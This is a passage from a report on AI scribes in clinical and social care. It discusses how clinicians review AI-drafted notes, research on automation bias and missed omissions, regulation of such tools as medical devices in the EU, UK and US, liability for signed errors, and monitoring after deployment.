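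Bruff argues that records should make the use of AI easier to identify, especially for courts and others who rely on them for decisions. A family who saw such a label would know that there may once have been a recording to check. In Dumfries and Galloway, the supplier deletes transcripts after at most 90 days. If a decision about support arrived ten weeks after the assessment, the family would have less than three weeks to challenge the note before the transcript was deleted. A council could avoid this by keeping the recording and transcript until the time for challenging the decision has passed, and by suspending deletion as soon as anyone disputes the note.

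## Designing human review

A family can dispute a note once it is in the record, but the person who signs the draft has the first chance to stop an error. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that relying on this person assumes the signer can find errors and actually reviews the draft. They argue that published studies of AI scribes provide little evidence for either assumption, because researchers have mostly measured time, workload and burnout.

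### What a reviewer needs

Mrs Pryce's GP was in the room, so she may notice that the draft leaves out the ibuprofen. A colleague who signs the GP's notes while she is on holiday sees only a fluent page with no obvious errors. Even the GP needs the recording to settle some questions, such as whether the daughter said 40 or 80 milligrams.

She also needs time. In simulations covered by *For the record*, a 2026 review of scribes in dentistry and wider healthcare, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The GP in the earlier workload example took 4.5 minutes to write a note herself, so editing at that pace would save her no time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers who analysed 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors concluded that fixing mistakes in AI-drafted messages can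 also take up doctors' time.

Reviewers must be free to discard a bad draft. This is easy for a senior GP, but harder for a new care worker whose manager has already scheduled another visit in the time the AI was expected to save.

Finally, reviewers need a reason to doubt the drafts. After fifty good drafts in a row, most people will skim the next one. Managers can counter this by showing staff errors found in the organisation's own audits, ideally from the product they use and the kind of visit they handle.

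### Why omissions are hard to see

The GP can question "chest clear" because it is on the screen, but she has to compare the note with her memory of the conversation to notice the missing ibuprofen. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI tends to fill gaps with plausible language, which can mask omissions. For example, "continues her regular medicines" sounds complete even if the note leaves out a drug she mentioned.

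AI checkers are especially weak at detecting omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes and either removed a known fact or added or altered one. They then compared the scores that AI models gave the flawed and intact versions. Across eight ways of setting up the check, results ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

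Rewording the question barely helped the model find omissions. It did better when made to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, which replaces a general search for gaps with specific questions. The version that found the most omissions flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the intact ones. It still failed when the fact remained elsewhere in the note.

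Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians who reviewed the drafts caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. Reviewing a message is a different task from reviewing a consultation note, so the study doesn't settle whether omissions are harder for GPs to find, but it suggests that GPs could miss most errors of both kinds.

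### When doctors receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors trained to question it. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unaltered, and the other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

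Three physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

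The averages probably understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. If the averages cover all six cases, and the three with sound advice were unaffected, the loss in the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the flawed-advice group may never have seen the errors.

Training did not prevent the effect, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced it. The trial was also small. Its results cover 44 participants, although the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 as enrolled. The doctors worked from written cases and could not question or examine a patient. But clinicians also accept wrong advice in real clinics, as the Kenyan clinicians who adopted harmful recommendations did.

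Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would lower doctors' scores. A respected colleague who confidently suggested the same wrong diagnosis might have lowered them as much. Qazi and colleagues can't rule this out, because both groups in their study received advice from the same chatbot. Testing the objection would require another group that received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook.

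The objection is a good one, and it affects the choice of remedy. If doctors defer to any fluent, confident source, telling them to distrust computers won't help much, and they need a quick way to check the evidence. But the objection doesn't make the tool safer, because a popular product can give the same bad advice in hundreds of surgeries, while a mistaken colleague misleads a few people.

### Warning lights

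Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested such a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic light. This rating was based on the average of ratings from three AI models from different families.

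The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to flawed advice in the earlier trial. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The interval includes benefits too small to justify much expense.

Since the trial presented the cues together, it can't show which one worked. An average score also can't show whether doctors became better at spotting errors or just more suspicious, which would lead them to reject some good advice too. The researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect these more easily than a model's natural mistakes, which several models might share.

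If a scribe supplier put a similar traffic light on draft notes, a note missing the ibuprofen could still get a green light, because AI checkers are bad at detecting omissions. The GP might then stop checking it.

### How many errors reviewers catch

None of the studies in this section planted errors in a live scribe's notes and counted how many the clinicians caught. The closest studies used other documents or errors that arose naturally.

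*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, but the least experienced left it in. This is encouraging, but it is only one error, and it may have been easy to spot. The audit also found six omissions. When physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so many of these omissions were probably unimportant.

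*For the record* reports a larger effect in notes produced by speech recognition, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. Reviewers may catch fewer of a language model's mistakes, because these tend to read smoothly, while speech recognition often leaves a visibly wrong word in the sentence.

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor and colleagues studied an AI scribe in clinical use. The 31 physicians in the study used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. Only the physicians looked for errors, so the results exclude any errors they missed.

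### How many errors remain

A simple formula links the quality of the drafts to the quality of the signed notes:

remaining error rate = initial rate × (1 − share caught)

Fox and colleagues' audit of three scribes found a clear error in about 31 of every 100 drafts. If we assume that reviewers catch and correct 60% of the faulty notes, about 12 (31 × 0.4) are still faulty after signing. The table shows how this number changes with the assumed percentage.

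| Share caught | Where the figure comes from | Faulty notes left per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Review of speech-recognition notes | 4 |
| 60% | Assumption | 12 |
| 25% to 33% | Errors planted in AI-drafted messages | 21 to 23 |

The formula treats a faulty note as either fixed or not, but some notes have more than one error. Fox and colleagues estimated about 265 distinct errors in 177 faulty notes, or about 1.5 per note. Suppose half the faulty notes have one error and half have two, and the GP catches each error 60% of the time. She would then fully correct only 36% of the notes with two errors, leaving about 16 notes in 100 faulty instead of 12.

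Fatigue reduces the share of faulty notes caught. The protocol for the 2025 trial raises the possibility that mounting cognitive demands affect doctors' decisions during a session. As an illustration with assumed figures, if the GP catches 60% of faulty notes in the first half of her clinic and 40% in the second, she averages 50%, and about 16 notes in 100 remain faulty.

Signing late has a similar effect, because the GP relies mainly on her memory to catch omissions. By seven in the evening she has seen 20 people and may not remember whether she listened to Mrs Pryce's chest. Suppose she catches 60% of faulty notes when she signs straight after the visit but 30% when she signs in the evening. If she leaves 30 of every 100 notes until the evening, about 15 of the 100 will still be faulty after she signs them. If she leaves them all, about 22 will be.

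Halving the number of faulty drafts has the same effect as raising the share that reviewers catch from 60% to 80%, since either change leaves about six faulty notes in 100. Choosing a more accurate AI scribe may well be easier than getting tired reviewers to read more carefully.

### Comparing ways to review

The organisation can also change how people review. The times in this table are rough estimates for planning.

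| Design | Errors it can catch | Errors it will probably miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from each sentence to the recording | Fabrications, wrong doses, reversed meanings | Omissions, and anything nobody said aloud | A few seconds per link, and storage of the recording |
| Separate confirmation of allergies and medicines | Wrong, missing or outdated medicines | Invented examinations | Two minutes per patient |
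| Clinician's judgement before AI advice | Bad advice that would have displaced a sound opinion | Mistakes the clinician and the AI share | One minute per case |
| Second review of high-risk notes | Errors the signer overlooked | Facts missing from every source | Five to ten minutes of a colleague's time |
| Review by the patient or a relative | Wrong history, missing events, confused speakers | Technical errors | Staff time to explain and correct |

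Links from a draft note to its source save the reviewer from searching a whole recording for one sentence. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models to Support Chart Review* describes a pilot of AI summaries for patients with heart failure, with key details linked to the source documents. Physicians who often relied on the summaries tended to finish their tasks faster without losing accuracy, but they may have differed in other ways from those who relied on them less. Summarising a record also differs from drafting a note from speech. TechTarget describes another system with citations, which drafted summaries for 384 hospital discharges. Doctors used its text in 57% of cases, which shows that they found it useful but not that they checked the citations.

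Links from a note's sentences to the transcript don't help a GP find omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. A supplier could partly solve this by highlighting the parts of the transcript that the note doesn't draw on. The GP would then see the daughter's remark about ibuprofen highlighted, probably along with a lot of small talk.

**Separate confirmation** means checking medicines and allergies as a separate task, rather than relying on noticing mistakes while reading the whole note. It targets the largest group of errors in Fox and colleagues' audit, some of them potentially fatal. But this group made up only 18% of the findings, so even a perfect check of medicines would leave most of the other errors in place.

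Review also takes more time than it seems to. If six of the GP's 20 patients each need two minutes of review, that takes 12 minutes a day, which is more than the nine minutes the scribe saved her in the earlier example.

Having clinicians **make their own judgement before they see the AI's advice** should stop the AI's suggestion from becoming their starting point, which seems to have happened to the reviewer of the NHS medication records. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared both orders in a randomised trial with 70 American doctors. Some doctors saw an AI model's opinion first, while the others wrote their own answers before consulting it and could then revise them.

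Scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor did, a difference that could be due to chance. For the final diagnosis and next steps, scores were 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16) when doctors saw the AI's advice first. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI working alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it, so following its advice early helped. The trial can't show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

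Writing an answer first lets the doctor and the organisation see what the AI changed. Among doctors who did this, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 8%. Cases took an average of 57 seconds longer than when the AI's answer came first, though that difference could be due to chance.

The doctors' answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where doctors pasted in their answers before asking for its opinion, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A GP who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down her own view and keep it out of the prompt.

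A second reviewer helps most if their mistakes are independent of those made by the GP who signed the note. Suppose the GP leaves errors in 12 of every 100 notes. If a colleague catches 60% of those faulty notes, about five remain. But the errors the GP missed are likely to be the harder ones to spot, and the colleague wasn't at the consultation, so they might catch only 30%, leaving more than eight. Listening to the recording or phoning the patient would help more than rereading the note.

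Few organisations have the resources to do this for every note. They could reserve it for notes signed late and notes about people who take ten or more medicines or have just left hospital. AI could help choose other notes to review. In Fox and colleagues' audit of scribes, about 15 notes in 100 had an omission. At the detection rates in their later paper, an AI check would correctly flag five or six of those and wrongly flag about five of the other 85. This estimate is optimistic, because the flagging thresholds set on the test notes did not carry over to real scribes' notes. The method costs a few cents a note, but it would miss most omissions.

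Patients and relatives know things that no reviewer can find in the record. The case for involving them in review rests mostly on common sense and anecdote. MDLinx's *‘Please, please proofread your AI notes’* starts from one patient's plea and gives doctors a checklist, which includes verifying dates and the duration of symptoms and making sure the note doesn't turn a short illness into a chronic one. Patients can often judge these points, but they are less able to judge whether "spironolactone stopped" is a mistake unless somebody explains it in plain words.

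A relative may be better able to check the note for someone with dementia, but should read it only if the patient agrees or the relative has legal authority. Patients' checks should add to the clinician's review rather than replace it, since some people will never open the note.

### Keeping the skills that review depends on

A reviewer can spot a bad note only if she knows what a good one contains. Doctors have traditionally learned this by writing notes, which forces them to decide what matters and to justify a plan. Raka and colleagues expect reviewing notes to exercise clinical reasoning less than writing them does, noting that people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it.

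Using AI could damage clinicians' skills in three ways. Deskilling is losing an ability they already have, never-skilling is failing to develop it, and mis-skilling is adopting the AI's errors and biases as their own. Doctors in training are most exposed to never-skilling, and they also have the strongest incentive to use an AI scribe. Raka and colleagues report that, in the study of five US health systems, resident physicians saved 94 minutes per eight scheduled hours, compared with an average of 13 minutes for all adopters.

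These are reasons to expect that using scribes will erode clinicians' skills, but they are not measurements of that loss. Raka and colleagues write that no study has established whether trainees catch errors in AI notes or whether their reasoning suffers. The least experienced physician was the one who left the invented splint in a discharge note, which hints that inexperienced doctors may be more likely to miss such errors, but one case can't establish a pattern.

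Raka and colleagues propose regular exercises without AI, in which trainees write a full note after a simulated visit. They also suggest planting errors in simulated notes and comparing the number trainees think they caught with the number they actually caught. An organisation could use the same exercise to replace the assumed 60% catch rate with its own figure. If 12 clinicians each reviewed ten notes with one planted error in each, the 120 results would estimate a 60% catch rate to within about 9 percentage points either way, or somewhat less precisely if catch rates vary a lot between clinicians. The result is probably a best case, because people read more carefully when they know they're being tested.

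### A review procedure for Mrs Pryce

Mrs Pryce is 84 and has just left hospital on eleven medicines, so a quick read of the note isn't enough. Her GP could review it like this.

1. **Confirm medicines and allergies before she leaves.** The GP goes through the list aloud with Mrs Pryce and her daughter, with the hospital letter open. She asks what is actually in the pill box and what they buy without a prescription. This should reveal both the old water tablet dose and the ibuprofen.
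2. **Say what the microphone can't see.** The GP describes the swollen ankles aloud and states which examinations she did and didn't do. She leaves the recorder on until the visitors are out of the door, so it catches the remark about Tuesday's fall.
3. **Write a short list before opening the draft.** It contains the facts that the next clinician must know: more breathless, wrong dose at home, ibuprofen, a fall, no longer going upstairs. If she wants AI advice, she also writes down her own explanation for the breathlessness, and keeps it out of the prompt.
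4. **Compare the draft with the list, then check the risky sentences.** The GP looks for each fact in the place where a colleague would look for it. She then uses the links to check every dose, every "not", every examination, and every treatment the note describes as started or stopped. "Chest clear" comes out, and "spironolactone stopped" becomes "consider stopping if kidney tests are worse".
5. **Sign before the next patient, or don't sign yet.** If she runs out of time, she adds her short list to the record under her own name and leaves the draft marked as unchecked, so that nobody prescribes from it.
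6. **Ask the pharmacist for a second check.** Within two days, the practice pharmacist telephones the daughter, with Mrs Pryce's permission, and writes down what her mother is taking before looking at the GP's note. The practice keeps the recording until they have resolved any differences.
7. **Give the family something to correct.** Mrs Pryce and her daughter take home a plain summary of the medicine changes, the warning signs that need an urgent call, and a number to ring if anything is wrong.

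The steps might take the GP four extra minutes and the pharmacist ten. Two patients a day like Mrs Pryce would use eight of the nine minutes that the scribe saved each day in the earlier example, so the practice would have to set aside time for these reviews when it plans its clinics.

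## Meeting legal requirements for human oversight

The seven steps for Mrs Pryce go further than any law described here requires of a GP. But some of these laws have requirements that careful reading can't meet, such as software that a nurse can override.

Who checks the software depends largely on whether it is a medical device. If it is, the supplier has to show that it is safe and works as claimed, and for riskier products an outside body checks the evidence before sale. If it isn't, the organisation that uses it is responsible for most of the checking.

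### When software counts as a medical device

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its supplier intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, applies this test to AI scribes. The agency judges the supplier's intention from the product's instructions, labelling and advertising.

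Plain transcription is not a medical purpose. Neither is summarising a conversation, drafting a letter or suggesting clinical codes, as long as a clinician reviews the result and the software adds no clinical advice. For example, the scribe can suggest the code for heart failure if Mrs Pryce's GP says "heart failure", but it would be deducing a diagnosis if it worked that out from her breathlessness and swollen ankles. A reminder that the allergy field is empty wouldn't make the scribe a medical device.

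Software that produces summaries suggesting a diagnosis is a medical device, even if an on-screen warning tells doctors not to rely on them. Advertising alone can also make a product a device. If two suppliers sell identical scribes and only one claims that its product "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", only that one is a device. If a GP asks a plain scribe for a diagnosis, that misuse doesn't by itself change the product's status, but the MHRA expects suppliers to design against reasonably foreseeable misuse.

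A falls score is harder to classify, and the MHRA gives no example of one. The British definition of a medical device covers preventing disease, but for injuries it lists only diagnosis, monitoring, treatment, alleviation and compensation. A supplier could therefore argue that software for preventing broken hips isn't a medical device. That argument is weaker if the score is meant to prompt a doctor to check for low blood pressure or change a water tablet. A buyer should ask for the supplier's reasoning in writing.

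Devices fall into four risk classes: I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III (highest). In Great Britain, software that gives decisive information for a diagnosis is normally in class IIa, which requires a certificate from an outside body. Much other software is in class I, where suppliers declare their own compliance.

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which also applies in Northern Ireland, uses a similar test of purpose but puts more software in the higher classes. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, and the class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. American law also uses a test of purpose, but it exempts some advice tools if clinicians can check the reasoning.

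| Tool | EU | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transcription | Probably not a device | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Summary that suggests a diagnosis | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, normally class IIa | Device, unless it meets the conditions for exempt decision support |
| Falls score | Probably a device if it guides diagnosis or treatment | Unclear, depends on the stated purpose | Depends on its data, its urgency and how well it explains itself |

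Doctors have criticised the British approach. The Royal College of Physicians warns that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how suppliers market them. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports the objection that doctors will have to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

The MHRA's example of identical scribes supports the college's point. An invented aspirin allergy in a note is just as dangerous when the product was sold for paperwork. But classing every scribe as a device might achieve less than the critics hope, because a plain scribe could well be in class I. Its supplier would then have to register it and report serious incidents, but no outside body would check its error rate before sale.

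### High-risk tools under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, a 2024 law that covers many industries, adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. A falls score in class IIa and a summary that suggests diagnoses would normally be high-risk, but a plain scribe would not.

The Act also lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the system is a medical device, including sorting emergency patients by urgency and helping public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task, but the supplier has to document that judgement.

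These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products.

Article 14 covers the supplier, which the Act calls the provider. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page explains, the provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it in use. For the falls score on Mrs Pryce's ward, the nurse would need to be able to:

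- understand what the score can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, such as what a 30% risk means
- ignore or override the score
- stop the system safely

Article 26 covers the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation using the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's main duties, which include following the instructions, managing the input data, monitoring the system, keeping its logs for at least six months and informing affected workers. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

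The article doesn't define "necessary support", which may be the hardest requirement for an overstretched hospital to meet. A nurse alone at night with 30 patients may have the training to question an alert and the authority to override it, but no time to do either. Until regulators or courts interpret the phrase, a hospital would be wise to treat staffing as part of it.

Many products already on sale will be exempt from the high-risk rules for years. If a supplier first sells its falls software in 2027 and a private hospital buys a copy in 2029, the duties apply under the Omnibus only if the design has changed significantly since August 2, 2028. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The law doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, which matters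 for software that suppliers update every few months.

In the meantime, device law requires the supplier of a diagnostic tool to control the tool's risks, produce clinical evidence, write instructions, obtain any certificate its class requires and carry out post-market surveillance. According to the European Commission, however, some products approved under older rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, so a buyer should ask which rules a certificate was issued under.

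The dates for devices may also change. Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports that the Commission wanted to remove medical devices from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, but Parliament and the member states refused. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) notes that a separate revision of device law could still make the device rules the main framework. The Omnibus requires the Commission to specify by August 2, 2027 where equivalent device rules can replace parts of the Act.

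Plain scribes are subject to one duty today, which applies to any AI system: providers and deployers have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, taking into account the people they will use the system on. Since the Omnibus, they no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level. A clinic in Lyon that records older patients, for example, should still train its doctors in how the scribe fails with these patients.

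### Safety duties in the NHS

In England, a scribe must meet NHS safety standards even if it isn't a medical device, according to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, an analysis for suppliers by the law firm Bird & Bird.

The supplier follows the DCB0129 standard, and the organisation using the product follows DCB0160. Each must produce a safety case (an evidence-based argument that the product is acceptably safe) and a hazard log (a list of the ways it could cause harm and the controls against each one). NHS England tells organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, obtain the supplier's safety case and complete a data protection assessment. These duties also apply during a pilot, which can last no longer than four months.

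Mrs Pryce's practice might enter "note omits a medicine bought without a prescription" in its hazard log, with "GP reviews the draft" as the control, but reviewers often miss omissions. The MHRA calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and expects device manufacturers to make the design safer first. By the same reasoning, asking every patient about non-prescription medicines is a stronger control than telling GPs to always check the output.

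According to NHS England's letter to NHS leaders, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), boards should make sure that a human reviews every output and that accountability for decisions based on it is clear. They should also secure contractual rights to audit the supplier and manage changes to the product, including changes to the AI model.

The letter and the scribing guidance are not legislation, though a court or inspector might use them to judge what a careful organisation would have done. The UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are binding, but the MHRA's guidance is the agency's interpretation of them, not a definitive statement of the law.

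### Independent review in the United States

Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device in 2016. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
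4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The current version, issued on January 29, replaced one from January 6. Unlike the conditions, which are law, the guidance is not binding.

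According to Frier Levitt, a law firm, the FDA wants the software or its labelling to support independent review by stating the intended use, the patients it is for, the data it needs and, in plain language, how the developers built and tested the algorithm. The National Law Review adds that the output should include information specific to the patient.

If a tool shows Mrs Pryce's GP only "worsening heart failure: 87%", the GP has nothing to check. If it shows that Mrs Pryce has gained two kilograms, that she takes ibuprofen and that her water tablet dose doesn't match the hospital letter, and links to the relevant guideline, the GP can check each point. A language model can still write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its answer, so the GP should judge the evidence itself rather than how convincing the explanation sounds.

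Before the 2026 guidance, software could qualify only if it offered a list of options. According to Hooper Lundy, another law firm, the FDA now won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. A single recommendation may be convenient for clinicians, but it gives them less reason to consider alternatives.

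Software that advises clinicians can still count as a medical device if its recommendations are time-critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA now considers urgency when judging whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently, because they may have no time to examine its basis. The agency hasn't defined "time-critical". The National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how automated the software is.

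A falls score could therefore be exempt or not, depending on its design. It has a reasonable case for exemption if it uses age, medicines and past falls to help a doctor plan next week's care, and shows the doctor those factors. A score that analyses a continuous signal from a chest sensor probably fails the first condition, and an alarm that gives a nurse only seconds to respond leaves no time for review.

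Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the wording of the fourth condition. The condition concerns what the supplier intends the software to enable, so a tool could meet it even if most doctors never opened the explanation. It is up to the organisation to measure whether they do.

### Notice and review in three states

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has no specific rule about telling patients that an AI scribe is in use. Some states have added their own rules, which the business news site PYMNTS summarises.

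- **Louisiana** requires a spoken disclosure before the recording starts.
- **Rhode Island** requires notice to the patient and a review of the note.
- **California** requires a disclaimer on AI messages to patients that no clinician has read.

California's rule covers messages to patients, not the clinical notes that a scribe drafts. If an AI system writes to a patient about her blood test, her doctor can either read the message first or send it unread with the disclaimer. State laws on recording conversations may also require consent. An organisation working in several states could simplify its training by having staff tell every patient aloud before they start recording, and by requiring a clinician to read every note and message.

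PYMNTS reports that nearly half of the 3,151 physicians in a Doximity survey described their institution's AI policies as "still evolving".

### Where social care falls between regimes

Most of these protections don't clearly apply when a council social worker in England uses a plain scribe while assessing how Mrs Pryce washes and cooks. The scribe isn't a medical device, and the NHS safety standards are for health software. NHS England addresses its scribing guidance to care settings too, but it sent its letter about boards' duties only to NHS organisations.

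The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates care homes and home-care agencies, and its rules apply with or without AI. Its inspectors may check whether a provider has deployed technology safely, trained staff and set up incident reporting, but the CQC doesn't certify AI scribes. Social workers also answer to a professional regulator, while home-care workers in England have no compulsory professional register. A rule that relies on the signer's professional duties therefore protects Mrs Pryce less when a care worker signs.

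Data protection law covers part of the gap by giving people in the UK a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Refusing Mrs Pryce home care could well be such a decision. If a manager approves the software's recommendation without considering it, that may not count as meaningful human involvement.

James Arrowsmith, a solicitor at Browne Jacobson, is concerned by the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that some staff use AI uncritically to complete parts of care plans or rewrite key documents. He thinks the tools could be shaping the details of decisions when they are meant only to transcribe evidence. His opinion is not a legal ruling, but a council could reduce the risk by banning its AI scribe from drafting the recommendation.

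In the EU, software that helps a public authority decide who receives essential support would be classed as high-risk from December 2027. An AI scribe that only transcribes the assessment probably would not, even though wrongly recording someone as "independent with meals" could change the decision. An English council can require a safety case and hazard log in its contract with the supplier.

In the United States, the exemption for decision support covers advice to health professionals, and Covington notes that the 2026 guidance doesn't address tools for patients and consumers. A supplier that sells a fall-risk score for home care to families or untrained aides can't assume that the exemption applies.

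### Who answers for a signed error

Suppose the GP signs a note containing "spironolactone stopped", a hospital doctor relies on it and withholds the medicine, and Mrs Pryce's heart failure gets worse. NHS England's guidance makes the GP responsible for reviewing the note, but doesn't settle who would have to pay compensation. It describes liability for AI as "complex and largely uncharted", with little case law.

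The GP's professional regulator could ask whether she checked the note properly. A court could also examine her conduct and that of the hospital doctor who withheld the medicine.

**The practice** is likely to be a main target of any claim. NHS England says that a trust or primary care provider may have a non-delegable duty of care, meaning it remains responsible to the patient even when someone else does part of the work. The practice could have to pay if nobody can show that another party is liable, or if the supplier has too little insurance.

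The supplier may still owe the practice money, depending on the contract. If the contract makes the practice responsible for every output, the practice would recover little. Before signing, the practice should ask who pays for harm from a known fault, whether the supplier must disclose errors other customers have found, and how much insurance the supplier carries. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. This should make it easier for injured patients to claim directly against suppliers.

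Malpractice law in the United States varies by state, and a patient might bring claims against the clinician, the employer or the supplier. The clinician's signature is evidence that they accepted the note, but it doesn't automatically release the employer or supplier from liability.

The RCP is concerned that the MHRA's approach leaves individual clinicians and trusts with responsibility that a regulated supplier would otherwise share. This concern is reasonable because a GP can't inspect the model or prevent an update, and she can't realistically check each note if her employer gives her 20 seconds to do it. Contracts and policies should make employers and suppliers answerable for these conditions, which they control.

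### Would a signature be enough?

Suppose a clinician signs an AI output without reading it. The table shows whether that signature would satisfy each rule.

| Rule | Status | Is the signature enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Law, not yet in application | No, the provider has to build in ways to understand, override and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Law, not yet in application | No, the person overseeing the system needs competence, training, authority and support |
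| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | NHS safety standards | No, both require a safety case and hazard log |
| NHS England's scribing guidance | Guidance | No, the user has to review the output before approving it |
| US independent-review condition | Law, interpreted in FDA guidance | No, a signature can't supply an explanation that the software lacks |
| Louisiana's notice rule | State law | No, the patient has to hear the disclosure before recording starts |
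| Rhode Island's notice and review rule | State law | No, it requires notice and an actual review |
| California's message rule | State law | No, the message needs a disclaimer if no clinician has read it |

The GP's signature doesn't show how long she spent on the draft. If Mrs Pryce's family complained, the short list of facts the GP wrote before opening the draft and her corrections to it would be better evidence of a real review.

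## Monitoring a tool within one organisation

The GP's corrections are also useful to her practice. If she corrects twice as many drafts in November as she did in June, the scribe may have got worse, or she may be seeing more complicated patients. The practice should be able to use post-deployment monitoring to find out which explanation is right.

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) says most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor AI comprehensively. Radiology has more AI tools approved by the US regulator than any other specialty, yet Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) reports that most of those in use lack robust performance monitoring. There are also few standard protocols for managing a tool over its lifetime or deciding when to retire it, according to researchers' discussions recorded in *Recent Advances, Applications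 and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2025).

### An owner and a baseline

IHI describes some organisations that share responsibility for each tool between a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. A GP surgery is unlikely to employ a data scientist, and three people who share responsibility can each assume that another is checking the results. One named person should therefore have time set aside for monitoring and the authority to switch the tool off.

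The owner's first job is to write a plan. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's three-part framework for monitoring whether a system is running properly, whether it is still accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. For each measure, the plan states when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do.

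Besides the baseline audit of clinicians' own notes before launch, the practice needs to audit the scribe's drafts from its first weeks of use so that later changes can be detected. This second audit should be large, because if the rate measured on 100 notes is 30%, the true rate could easily be 21% or 39%.

### Choosing measures

No single measure is enough, because each can improve for a bad reason or worsen for a good one.

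| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
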